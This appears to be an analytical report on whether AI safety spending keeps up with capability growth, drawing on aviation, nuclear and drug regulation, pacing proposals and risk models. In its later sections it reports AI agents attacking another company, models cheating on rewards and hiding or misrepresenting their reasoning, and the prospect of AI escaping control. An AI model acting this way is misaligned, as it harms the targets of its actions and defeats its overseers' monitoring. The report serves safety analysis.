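The first two would make some costs rise with the number of models a company builds. The speed limit could do more for safety research. Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days in which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Safety researchers could presumably use the model during that time, so they would get its labour first.

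*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would cause a delay of about two weeks if it lasted. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Based on a model, Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on research compute as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, and recommends combining them if politically feasible.

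Amodei prefers a rule that blocks models at certain capability levels unless their safety and security have improved to match. This would turn the original idea of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into law, and companies could no longer use competitors as an excuse for weakening it. As with a limit on risk, the difficulty is that somebody has to decide how much improvement is enough.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the regulations, and states to be free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both. Liability can make a company's safety spending rise with the harm its models could do, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

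### The case against binding rules

Slowing AI research also delays its benefits, which IFP thinks could include cures for diseases. IFP therefore favours policies that would be worth having even if the risks prove small, and warns against creating a regulator that a government is likely to misuse. Officials could, for instance, use the power to block a model to punish a company they dislike. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent such misuse, but Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

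American rules might also help China catch up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls and better security. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

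Some critics distrust the people proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A rule that slowed everyone could help the leader stay ahead. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that defects could endanger the public. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and fears that policymakers will rush to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

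A reader of the AI Futures Project objected that no existing US statute mentions compute allocation, so Congress would have to pass a new one, which could take too long. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate on AI safety after seeing the consequences of doing nothing.

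## How safety spending grew in aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals

Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals got many of their safety laws only after people had died. All three industries grew enormously during the twentieth century and now do a great deal of safety work, so people often suggest them as models for AI. If safety work grew automatically, it should have risen along with the number of flights, reactors and new drugs, but if it needed a deliberate push, it should have risen mostly after disasters, campaigns and laws.

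None of the three industries has a reliable total for safety spending, because safety is part of nearly everything an airline or a drug company pays for. The closest measures are regulators' staff and budgets, the time it takes to get a licence, and the cost of testing a product before sale.

### Aviation: more flights and fewer deaths

The risk of dying on a commercial flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. MIT News reports this from a 2024 study by the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, and ScienceAlert gives the study's figures for the earlier decades:

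| Period | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968 to 1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978 to 1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988 to 1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998 to 2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008 to 2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018 to 2022 | 13.7 million |

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 22% more departures in the decade to 2025 than in the previous decade, and a fatal accident rate 60% lower, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved. Boeing left out the Air India crash of June 2025 because an international working group had classified its cause as undetermined. Including it would barely change the accident rate but would raise the decade's deaths on board by more than a fifth. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025.

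Some aviation safety work grows with traffic, without any new law. An airline that doubles its fleet has to train about twice as many pilots and pay for about twice as much maintenance. But safety work per flight has often increased after crashes. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. In 1958, after several more collisions, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to run a single system of air traffic control.

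In 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a hill, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction. A United crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The crash led to a confidential system for sharing such information, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots can report their mistakes to it with some protection from punishment. The system costs very little compared with what airlines spend on aircraft, so spending is a poor guide to how much a safety measure achieves.

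After two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, a presidential commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The FAA, airlines and manufacturers set up a joint team to study accident data and agree on improvements. Arnold Barnett (2019) reports that the risk of death on a US airline flight fell from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15, a drop of 95%. The starting years included several major crashes, so part of the drop was probably a return to normal, but luck can't explain most of a drop this large that lasted nine years.

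Growth can also bring in less safe companies. After the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, new airlines entered the market. *Airline Safety*, a study of jet travel up to 1986, found that the new airlines had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established ones, and that this excess cancelled out nearly half of the recent improvement in domestic jet safety, even though most of the new airlines had never had a fatal crash. AI has a similar problem when careful developers improve their safety but less careful ones catch up with their capabilities.

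### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Delegation makes some safety work grow automatically, because a manufacturer that designs more aircraft also has to pay more people to check them, but those people are checking their own employer's aircraft.

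Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Late in development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful without key FAA staff knowing. Faulty sensor readings led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

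Investigators for a House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had made faulty assumptions and concealed information about the 737 MAX, and that FAA oversight was grossly insufficient. The aircraft was grounded in the United States for 20 months, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars. In December 2020 Congress passed a law giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who do safety checks on its behalf. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. The FAA then sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and limited production.

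Flying was safer on average than ever when the 737 MAX crashes happened, so an industry's average safety is a poor guide to any one company's. Boeing counts 0.27 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million MAX departures, more than three times the rate of the previous generation of 737s. The commercial penalty for selling an unsafe aircraft was huge, but Boeing took the risk under pressure from a competitor.

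### Nuclear power: a boom that outgrew its regulator

Safety staffing during a boom is better documented in nuclear power. US utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, according to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The regulator at the time was the Atomic Energy Commission, which also had the job of promoting nuclear power. Between 1965 and 1970, its caseload of licences and inspections rose by about 600%, but its regulatory staff grew by only about 50%.

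That is an elasticity of about 0.21 (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 7), similar to the 0.1 to 0.24 estimated for AI safety staff relative to frontier developers' compute spending. The work was also getting harder, because utilities were ordering reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts when operating experience was limited to units of 200 megawatts or less. The NRC history calls this "design by extrapolation" and describes an overwhelmed staff and angry utilities. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

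Rules then multiplied, well before the Three Mile Island accident that people usually blame for them. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, dates the change to about 1970. Environmental groups had begun to challenge new reactors, and in 1971 a court ruled that the AEC had to assess their full environmental impact. In 1973 alone, AEC staff issued 36 new guides to designing or building nuclear plants, though some explained existing rules. The average review for an operating licence lengthened from 21 months before the ruling to 82 months for applications made after it.

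Benson also asked whether the extra scrutiny made reactors safer. A reactor whose licence review took 1% longer later reported about 0.4% fewer safety problems a month, such as emergency shutdowns or failed safety equipment. By that estimate, a reactor whose review took four times as long would report about 42% fewer. Benson compared reactors in the same calendar year and allowed for their age, size and builders' experience, but warns that the link may not be causal. The time spent reviewing construction permits had no clear relationship with safety, and neither did the number of documents a state government submitted. So some of the delay may have made reactors safer, while other parts of the process added very little.

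### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and long-term studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident, but about 144,000 people left their homes.

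The NRC, which had taken over regulation in 1975, tightened requirements for training operators, began stationing at least two inspectors at every plant and made utilities plan for evacuations. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, notes that Congress and the NRC also put the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants before the accident, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on, so the NRC set up an office to do both.

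The utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, because they had realised that an accident at any plant could threaten all of them. INPO inspects each plant about every two years against standards that often go beyond the law, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. It has about 375 staff, including people on loan from utilities, and a budget of about $110 million. Utilities with poor ratings can pay more for insurance, and INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix serious problems. It keeps its ratings confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, so the public can't check them.

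INPO is a good example of competitors paying for safety together. Its dues depend on how many sites and reactors each utility has, so its income could grow with the industry. But the utilities set it up only after an accident frightened them, and they all already needed a government licence to operate, so a careless utility couldn't ignore the others and take their customers.

Benson estimates that a typical American reactor filed 97% fewer safety reports in 2020 than in 1984. Most of that fall came before a change in the reporting rules, so the change can't be the main explanation. Besides safety rules, plant owners had a financial reason to improve, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money. Benson cites research by Davis and Wolfram showing that plants became more reliable after they were sold to companies competing in electricity markets, so commercial pressure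 seems to have helped here, unlike at Boeing.

### Whether safety costs stopped nuclear growth

US utilities stopped applying for reactor construction permits after 1978, so the boom had ended before Three Mile Island. Safety rules may still have contributed to its end by making reactors more expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that costs rose even when companies built the same standard design repeatedly. In three of the four designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

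Researchers attributed 72% of the cost increase for one common type of nuclear plant between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervising workers. The causes included new safety rules, which made builders revise designs and redo finished work, and poor management. Workers at six plants were unproductive for about 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or because too many crews were working in the same place.

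Eash-Gates and colleagues could separate the causes more precisely only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that holds in radioactive material during an accident. Direct interference from safety requirements, such as inspectors slowing work, accounted for about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017. This estimate covers only the containment building, whose direct cost was just 3 to 4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987.

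The 30% also leaves out indirect effects of safety. The biggest cost increase after 1987 came from a steel shell five times as thick as before, part of a new design that could cool the reactor without operator action. Eash-Gates and colleagues count this change as research and development, although safety was one of its aims. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for much more of the increase in costs. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, but it is right that a narrow definition of safety costs can understate them.

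Delays were especially expensive because utilities borrowed heavily to build. A utility that has spent $1 billion on a reactor and pays 10% interest will owe another $331 million if it has to wait three more years to open it. Safety rules therefore probably helped end the boom. But interest rates were high in the early 1980s and utilities had overestimated demand for electricity, both of which would have hurt the industry under any rules.

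The end of the boom also made safety easier to fund. With few new plants to license, the NRC could assign more of its staff to the existing plants, which numbered about 100. Safety effort per reactor rose partly because the number of reactors had stopped growing, so nuclear power is a poor precedent for safety keeping up with an industry that is still growing.

### What nuclear fees do and don't guarantee

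Nuclear companies pay for most of their own regulation. The law requires the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover about 100% of its budget through fees, after certain exclusions, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) reports that the NRC requested $971.5 million, of which about $152 million was excluded from fee recovery. That left about $819.4 million for companies to pay, according to the NRC.

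The fees that nuclear companies pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keep it from competing for taxpayers' money, but they don't make its budget grow with the industry. Congress sets the budget, and the NRC then divides the cost among the companies. If the number of reactors doubled and Congress left the budget unchanged, the fee per reactor would fall by about half.

A regulator with secure funding can still lose its independence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its rules wholesale, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, the first such dismissal in the agency's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. In June 2026 the NRC capped many of its fees to encourage new nuclear projects (NRC, 2026). Companies and politicians wanted more reactors, partly to power AI data centres,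 so growth in one industry can create pressure to loosen the rules in another.

### Pharmaceuticals: two disasters and two half-finished laws

In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law didn't require safety tests, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to seize the product for a labelling offence. The company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

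Congress had been arguing about a stronger drug law since 1933. The deaths led it to pass one in June 1938 that required companies, for the first time, to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. The thalidomide disaster had a similar effect. Around 1960, pregnant women in dozens of countries took thalidomide as a sedative or for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Few American babies were affected because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

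Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, which grew out of hearings on high prices, was in trouble in Congress until the thalidomide story reached American newspapers in July 1962. In October, Congress passed a version that required companies to prove that new drugs worked as well as that they were safe. Yet FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had blocked thalidomide under the 1938 law, and a test of whether it worked would not have revealed the birth defects. The disaster got the bill passed, but much of its content came from people working on other problems with drugs. This fits the argument that a frightened public adopts whatever plan is ready.

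The new laws added a large cost to every drug. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that the industry spent $83 billion on research and development in 2019, about ten times its annual spending in the 1980s after adjusting for inflation. In 2016 the economist Joseph DiMasi and two co-authors estimated that each approved drug cost $2.6 billion, including spending on failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. The same method gives an estimate of $179 million, at the same prices, for drugs developed mostly in the 1970s, so the cost had risen fourteenfold.

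Critics point out that the $2.6 billion estimate comes from confidential company data and that DiMasi's research centre receives industry funding. Almost half of it is the cost of investors' capital rather than money spent on research. A 2020 study by Olivier Wouters and colleagues, which used public data on 63 drugs, found a median of about $1 billion. It covered different companies and drugs, so it doesn't show that DiMasi's figure was wrong for his sample. Neither figure is an estimate of safety spending, because trials also test whether a drug works.

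Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's law", with "Moore" spelled backwards. They partly blamed cautious regulators, since each disaster tends to add requirements that nobody later removes. They also blamed competition from good older drugs that are now cheap, companies' habit of adding staff and money without much thought, and too much faith in laboratory screening of chemicals. Drug approvals rose again in the 2010s. As with nuclear costs, safety rules explain some of the lost productivity, but nobody knows exactly how much.

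Pharmaceuticals also have no measure of harm as clear as deaths per flight. Many patients are already ill, and doctors may not notice when a drug makes a common disease slightly more common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it. The United States has had no repeat of the sulfanilamide disaster, which may be the best evidence that the 1938 law worked. In 2022, cough syrups containing the same poison were linked to the deaths of about 70 children in the Gambia, which had no laboratory able to test them.

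### A regulator paid by application

Slow drug reviews, rather than a safety disaster, led to the FDA's main funding reform. By the early 1990s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug, which angered both companies and people with AIDS. Under a 1992 law, companies pay the FDA when they apply to sell a drug, and in return the FDA agrees to targets for how quickly it will decide. An application with new clinical data now costs more than $4 million. The total the FDA collects rises with its workload and with inflation, so its income is tied to the industry much more closely than the NRC's is.

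The FDA used the fees to hire hundreds of reviewers and cut review times sharply. But for the first ten years it could spend them only on reviewing new drugs, not on monitoring drugs already on sale. As the industry grew, its fees therefore paid for the work that companies wanted done quickly. After Vioxx was withdrawn, Congress passed a law in 2007 that let the FDA order new safety studies of drugs on the market and gave it more fee money for monitoring them.

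The deadlines may also have caused harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator that depended on fees for testing models could face the same pressure to finish on time.

### Whether spending followed growth or disasters

Industry growth, disasters and laws all increased total safety spending, which is the amount of activity multiplied by the safety spending per unit of activity. Growth increases the amount of activity. Once a law requires trials for every drug, a company that develops twice as many drugs will spend about twice as much on trials, an elasticity of about 1. Disasters and laws mostly increased the spending per unit. If a hypothetical industry grew fivefold while laws tripled the safety work on each product, its safety spending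 would grow fifteenfold, compared with fivefold from growth alone.

In the only boom with good figures, the regulatory workload of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) grew sevenfold, but its regulatory staff grew much less. AI safety looks more like the AEC's staffing than like drug trials, because few rules require a fixed amount of safety work for each model.

American nuclear rules tightened in the 1970s because of campaigners, courts and worries about larger reactors, before the country had a major accident at a commercial plant. This is the most hopeful precedent for people who want strict AI rules before a disaster, but the industry collapsed soon afterwards, which is a warning for those who also want growth. Where disasters did lead to laws, campaigners and officials had often already spent years working towards such laws.

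Industry growth might still be partly responsible for those laws. If flights double and the accident rate stays the same, crashes will double too, and each crash makes new rules more likely. In that sense, safety spending would grow automatically with the industry, but only after people had died, and the effect would weaken as accidents became rarer.

These three industries are also a biased sample, because people choose them as models for having ended up with strong safety rules. Cigarette sales also grew enormously in the twentieth century, and smoking killed millions of people after scientists had shown in the 1950s that it caused lung cancer. Including tobacco would weaken the case that visible harm leads to an adequate response.

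### What is different about AI

Aircraft, reactors and drugs all need a government licence before the public can use them. A company that skips the safety work can't sell its product, and its competitors face the same requirement. No current AI law requires such a licence for frontier models in general. Licensing before sale would also miss some of the danger, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Unlike an untested drug in a laboratory freezer, a model can cause harm outside the company while it is being tested, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

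AI is also changing much faster than these industries did. The drug law of 1938 passed about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths, and Congress took 21 months to respond to the second 737 MAX crash. Airline traffic barely changes in eight months. A developer whose compute spending quadruples every year would spend 2.5 times as much after eight months and 11 times as much after 21. By the time a law dealt with the model that caused a disaster, the company could be training a far more capable one.

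The older industries also learned from accidents that left other people able to respond. Even after a plane crash that killed everyone on board, investigators could recover the wreckage and find the cause, and manufacturers could change the next aircraft. Many AI accidents will probably be like this, including fraud, cyberattacks and agents that delete other people's files, and for those the history is fairly encouraging. It is much less encouraging for an AI that permanently escapes human control, because nobody would be in a position to investigate the accident and pass a law.

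## Whether the growth is fast enough if the required effort also rises

If the required effort rises with capability, as in a moving-target model, safety resources are growing fast enough only if they grow faster than the required effort does. A company whose compute quadruples in a year can double its safety budget and still build more dangerous models.

### The break-even condition

The simplest version of such a model is

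required effort = k × capability^a

The constant k sets the starting level, and a is the percentage by which the required effort rises when capability rises by 1%. If capability grows at a rate g, the required effort grows at a × g, so safety gains ground only when

growth rate of safety effort > a × g

The growth rates here are continuous, meaning they are the natural logarithms of yearly growth factors. If capability doubles every year and a is 1.5, safety effort has to grow by a factor of more than 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year.

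Nobody has measured a or the product a × g. The value of a depends on the units of capability, so a researcher who measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish will get a different value from one who uses training compute. The product doesn't depend on the units.

Suppose capability doubles every year, compute quadruples, and safety effort grows in one of three ways:

- Human growth: the number of safety researchers rises by 40% a year, the top of the estimated range for recent years, and nothing else changes.
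- AI-assisted growth: staff grows by 40% a year, and AI also speeds up 80% of each project. The AI's part becomes four times as fast every year, while people do the other 20% at their usual speed.
- Constant share of compute: safety effort rises in proportion to compute.

The last three columns give safety effort divided by required effort after four years, starting from 1:

| | Growth in safety effort | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
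|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human growth | 3.8 times | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| AI-assisted growth | 19 times | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Constant share of compute | 256 times | 64 | 16 | 1 |

Growth in human effort alone keeps up only if a is below about 0.49. Giving safety a constant share of compute keeps up until a reaches 2, but only if doubling the chips doubles the useful safety work. If safety work rises with the square root of compute, a constant share keeps up only until a reaches 1.

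In the AI-assisted case with a = 1, safety gains ground for two years, then loses it, and by the fifth year it is further behind than when it started. By then, the 20% of the work that people must do limits the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same bottleneck for AI research in general. If people had to do only 5% of each safety project instead of 20%, safety would stay ahead of its starting position for eight years.

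### Old knowledge, slow research and diminishing returns

The condition counts only the current year's effort against the danger, but researchers also use what earlier researchers learned. If effort has grown by 40% a year for a long time, the total ever done is about 3.5 times this year's effort. If effort then stays level, the total still rises by 29% the next year, compared with 40% if growth had continued. A pause in hiring therefore does less immediate damage than one would expect from headcount alone, provided that the old work still applies to the new models.

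Late funding can't always make up for lost time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that speeding up AI development shortens the useful life of each generation of models. If companies replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to work with AI at any given level of capability before a more dangerous system arrives.

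Effort may also have diminishing returns. If a 1% increase in effort produces only b percent more safety knowledge, with b below 1, the break-even condition becomes

growth rate of safety effort > a × g ÷ b

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and capability doubling every year, effort has to quadruple every year just to keep up.

### Gan's scenario

Gan's model of a single developer includes all three complications. The scenario starts when AI can do all of a company's coding and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, so the constant 5% for safety research amounts to eight times as much compute at the end as at the start.

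The risk of losing control of AI is

monthly risk = (state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−knowledge)

State risk accumulates each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves total step risk unchanged, but it gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. At the 5% share, knowledge grows fast enough to halve all later risk about every eight months.

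That isn't fast enough in this scenario. Gan's equations imply that, without any safety knowledge, the danger of each further step in capability would rise about 42-fold over the 18 months. Safety knowledge reduces that danger by a factor of 4.7, so each step is still about nine times as dangerous at the end as at the beginning. The total probability of catastrophe is 75%.

Giving safety more compute speeds up learning according to

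learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half the company's learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Holding the share constant at 14.8%, with the extra compute coming from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe to 58%.

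The same sacrifice by customers achieves more if it comes early. In Gan's best plan of this kind, safety gets more than a third of all compute at first, and its share falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level. The probability of catastrophe under this plan is 51%. Early safety work protects against more of the risk, and customers give up less for it because compute is still scarce and models are weaker.

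The early period takes up most of this scenario, though, because AI speeds up its own development. Capability takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to get the rest of the way. Three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months, when new safety research has very little time to produce useful results.

Lifland and colleagues gave the 75% only as an example. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the early-safety plan lowers it to 14%. Gan gets this result by scaling down all the dangers by the same factor, so the plan removes about half the accumulated risk in both cases.

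Other assumptions matter more for whether a constant share is enough. Gan also calculated the risk with different assumptions about safety research, keeping the underlying dangers fixed:

| Assumption | Safety gets 5% | Safety gets 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87% | 77% |
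| Part of learning grows with the amount of safety compute | 59% | 35% |
| Danger continues after the 18 months | over 99% | 99% |

The fifth row is the most relevant to automatic growth. In the baseline, learning depends on the share of compute that safety gets, so the eightfold growth in safety compute doesn't help. If the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of total compute, the same 5% share leaves a 59% risk instead of 75%. Growth alone therefore reduces the risk, but by less than making safety research 1.5 times as productive would.

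More time also helps. In a 36-month version, with the risk at full speed still set at 75%, the early-safety plan lowers the risk to 25% instead of 51%. Gan doesn't model rivals' reactions, which a company that gave a third of its compute to safety would have to worry about.

### Amodei's call to slow down

A developer can also meet the break-even condition by lowering g, the growth of capability. With a = 1 and safety effort growing by 40% a year, safety keeps up if capability doubles every 25 months instead of every 12.

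*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called on companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei had become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that capability had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

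Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from such weak models. They can learn a great deal from current models, so Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, safety lacks time as well as money. In the follow-up essay in November, Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

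Leaders of some other large AI companies joined the call within two days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was finding at the time that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled in speed. If capability grows at twice its old rate, so does the required effort. A safety programme that once had to grow by 40% a year to keep up would now have to grow by 96% (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96).

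The timing of a slowdown also matters. Lifland and colleagues warn that limiting capability research to a constant share of compute adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. They would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. This is compatible with Gan's result, since a company could spend heavily on safety research early and slow down most near the end.

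### Employees who fear their own models

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be safely released, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The Axios report, published on 24 November, relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

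The sources said that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. They also said that developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many existing methods will then stop working. In that case the required effort would jump, which the smooth formula with a constant a can't represent.

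OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company, and it pointed to a recent delay in training. Anthropic's first point is a good objection to keeping the best models inside the companies, an option employees were debating, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

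Anonymous sources are a biased sample, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. But they have seen models and tests that outsiders haven't, and Amodei expressed a similar concern publicly. Together, these accounts are fairly good evidence that safety work at the two companies was falling behind in 2026, even though both had more money and staff than ever. It isn't clear from them how much more effort would have been enough.

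### Whether later resources make early work redundant

If safety resources will soon grow much larger, someone deciding whether to work on safety now might conclude that others will do the work anyway. *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, by Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), gives a way to estimate how much this matters. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it in time should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done before the deadline. One extra year of work is then worth about 1 ÷ (total years of work).

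A field of 1,000 people with a deadline in five years does 5,000 researcher-years of work if it doesn't grow, and about 10,900 if it grows by 40% a year. Automatic growth therefore roughly halves the value of each extra researcher-year. In this calculation, it doesn't matter whether the extra year comes early or late, because later researchers would have solved the easy problems if an early researcher hadn't.

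The deadline matters far more. The growing field will have done only 2,400 researcher-years of work if the deadline comes after two years, but about 69,800 if it comes after ten. An extra researcher-year now is therefore worth 29 times as much in the first case. People who are unsure when dangerous AI will arrive should give extra weight to the possibility that it comes soon, before most of the automatic growth has happened.

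Early work can be valuable even if someone else would eventually do it. Suppose a researcher develops a safeguard in 2027 that AI would otherwise have developed in 2029. If the safeguard halves a catastrophe risk of 1% a year, having it two years earlier reduces the total risk by about one percentage point. After 2029 the researcher's work makes no further difference, unless it helped other people progress faster.

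### Training people and setting directions

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that different kinds of work are best done at different times. People are "nearsighted" about distant dangers, so research done decades in advance may address the wrong problem, or one that better tools will later make easy. Ord thought such research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

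Ord thought work that improves later work should come early. This includes finding out which problems matter most, training people and recruiting others. An hour of recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work, because recruits find further recruits. Research that must be done in a fixed order may also need an early start, though Ord was least certain about this.

In 2014, surveys of experts suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, so Ord favoured building the field first and leaving most of the specific research for later. The same reasoning now favours specific research much more. Researchers can study the failures of real AI agents, so they are less likely to work on the wrong problem, and there may be little time left for new recruits to bring in others.

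Automatic growth also weakens the case for general recruitment. A recruiter who brings in somebody who would have joined a year later anyway adds only one year of work to the field, rather than a whole career. But automatic growth strengthens the case for influencing what newcomers work on. Suppose an early researcher shows that AI control is a promising subject, and 1% of a 1,000-person field switches to it as a result. That is 10 researchers. If the field then grows fivefold and the share stays the same, 50 researchers will be working on AI control.

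Cotton-Barratt compared research useful if AI arrived within 20 years with research useful if it arrived in the five decades after that, and found that which was more valuable can depend on whether early work makes the field grow. Colleagues' median estimates implied that early arrival was about a fifth as likely as later arrival, but that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Research on early arrival was about three times as valuable if work today had no effect on later work, but research on later arrival was about one and a half times as valuable if work today made the field grow. The estimates varied widely and are now more than a decade old.

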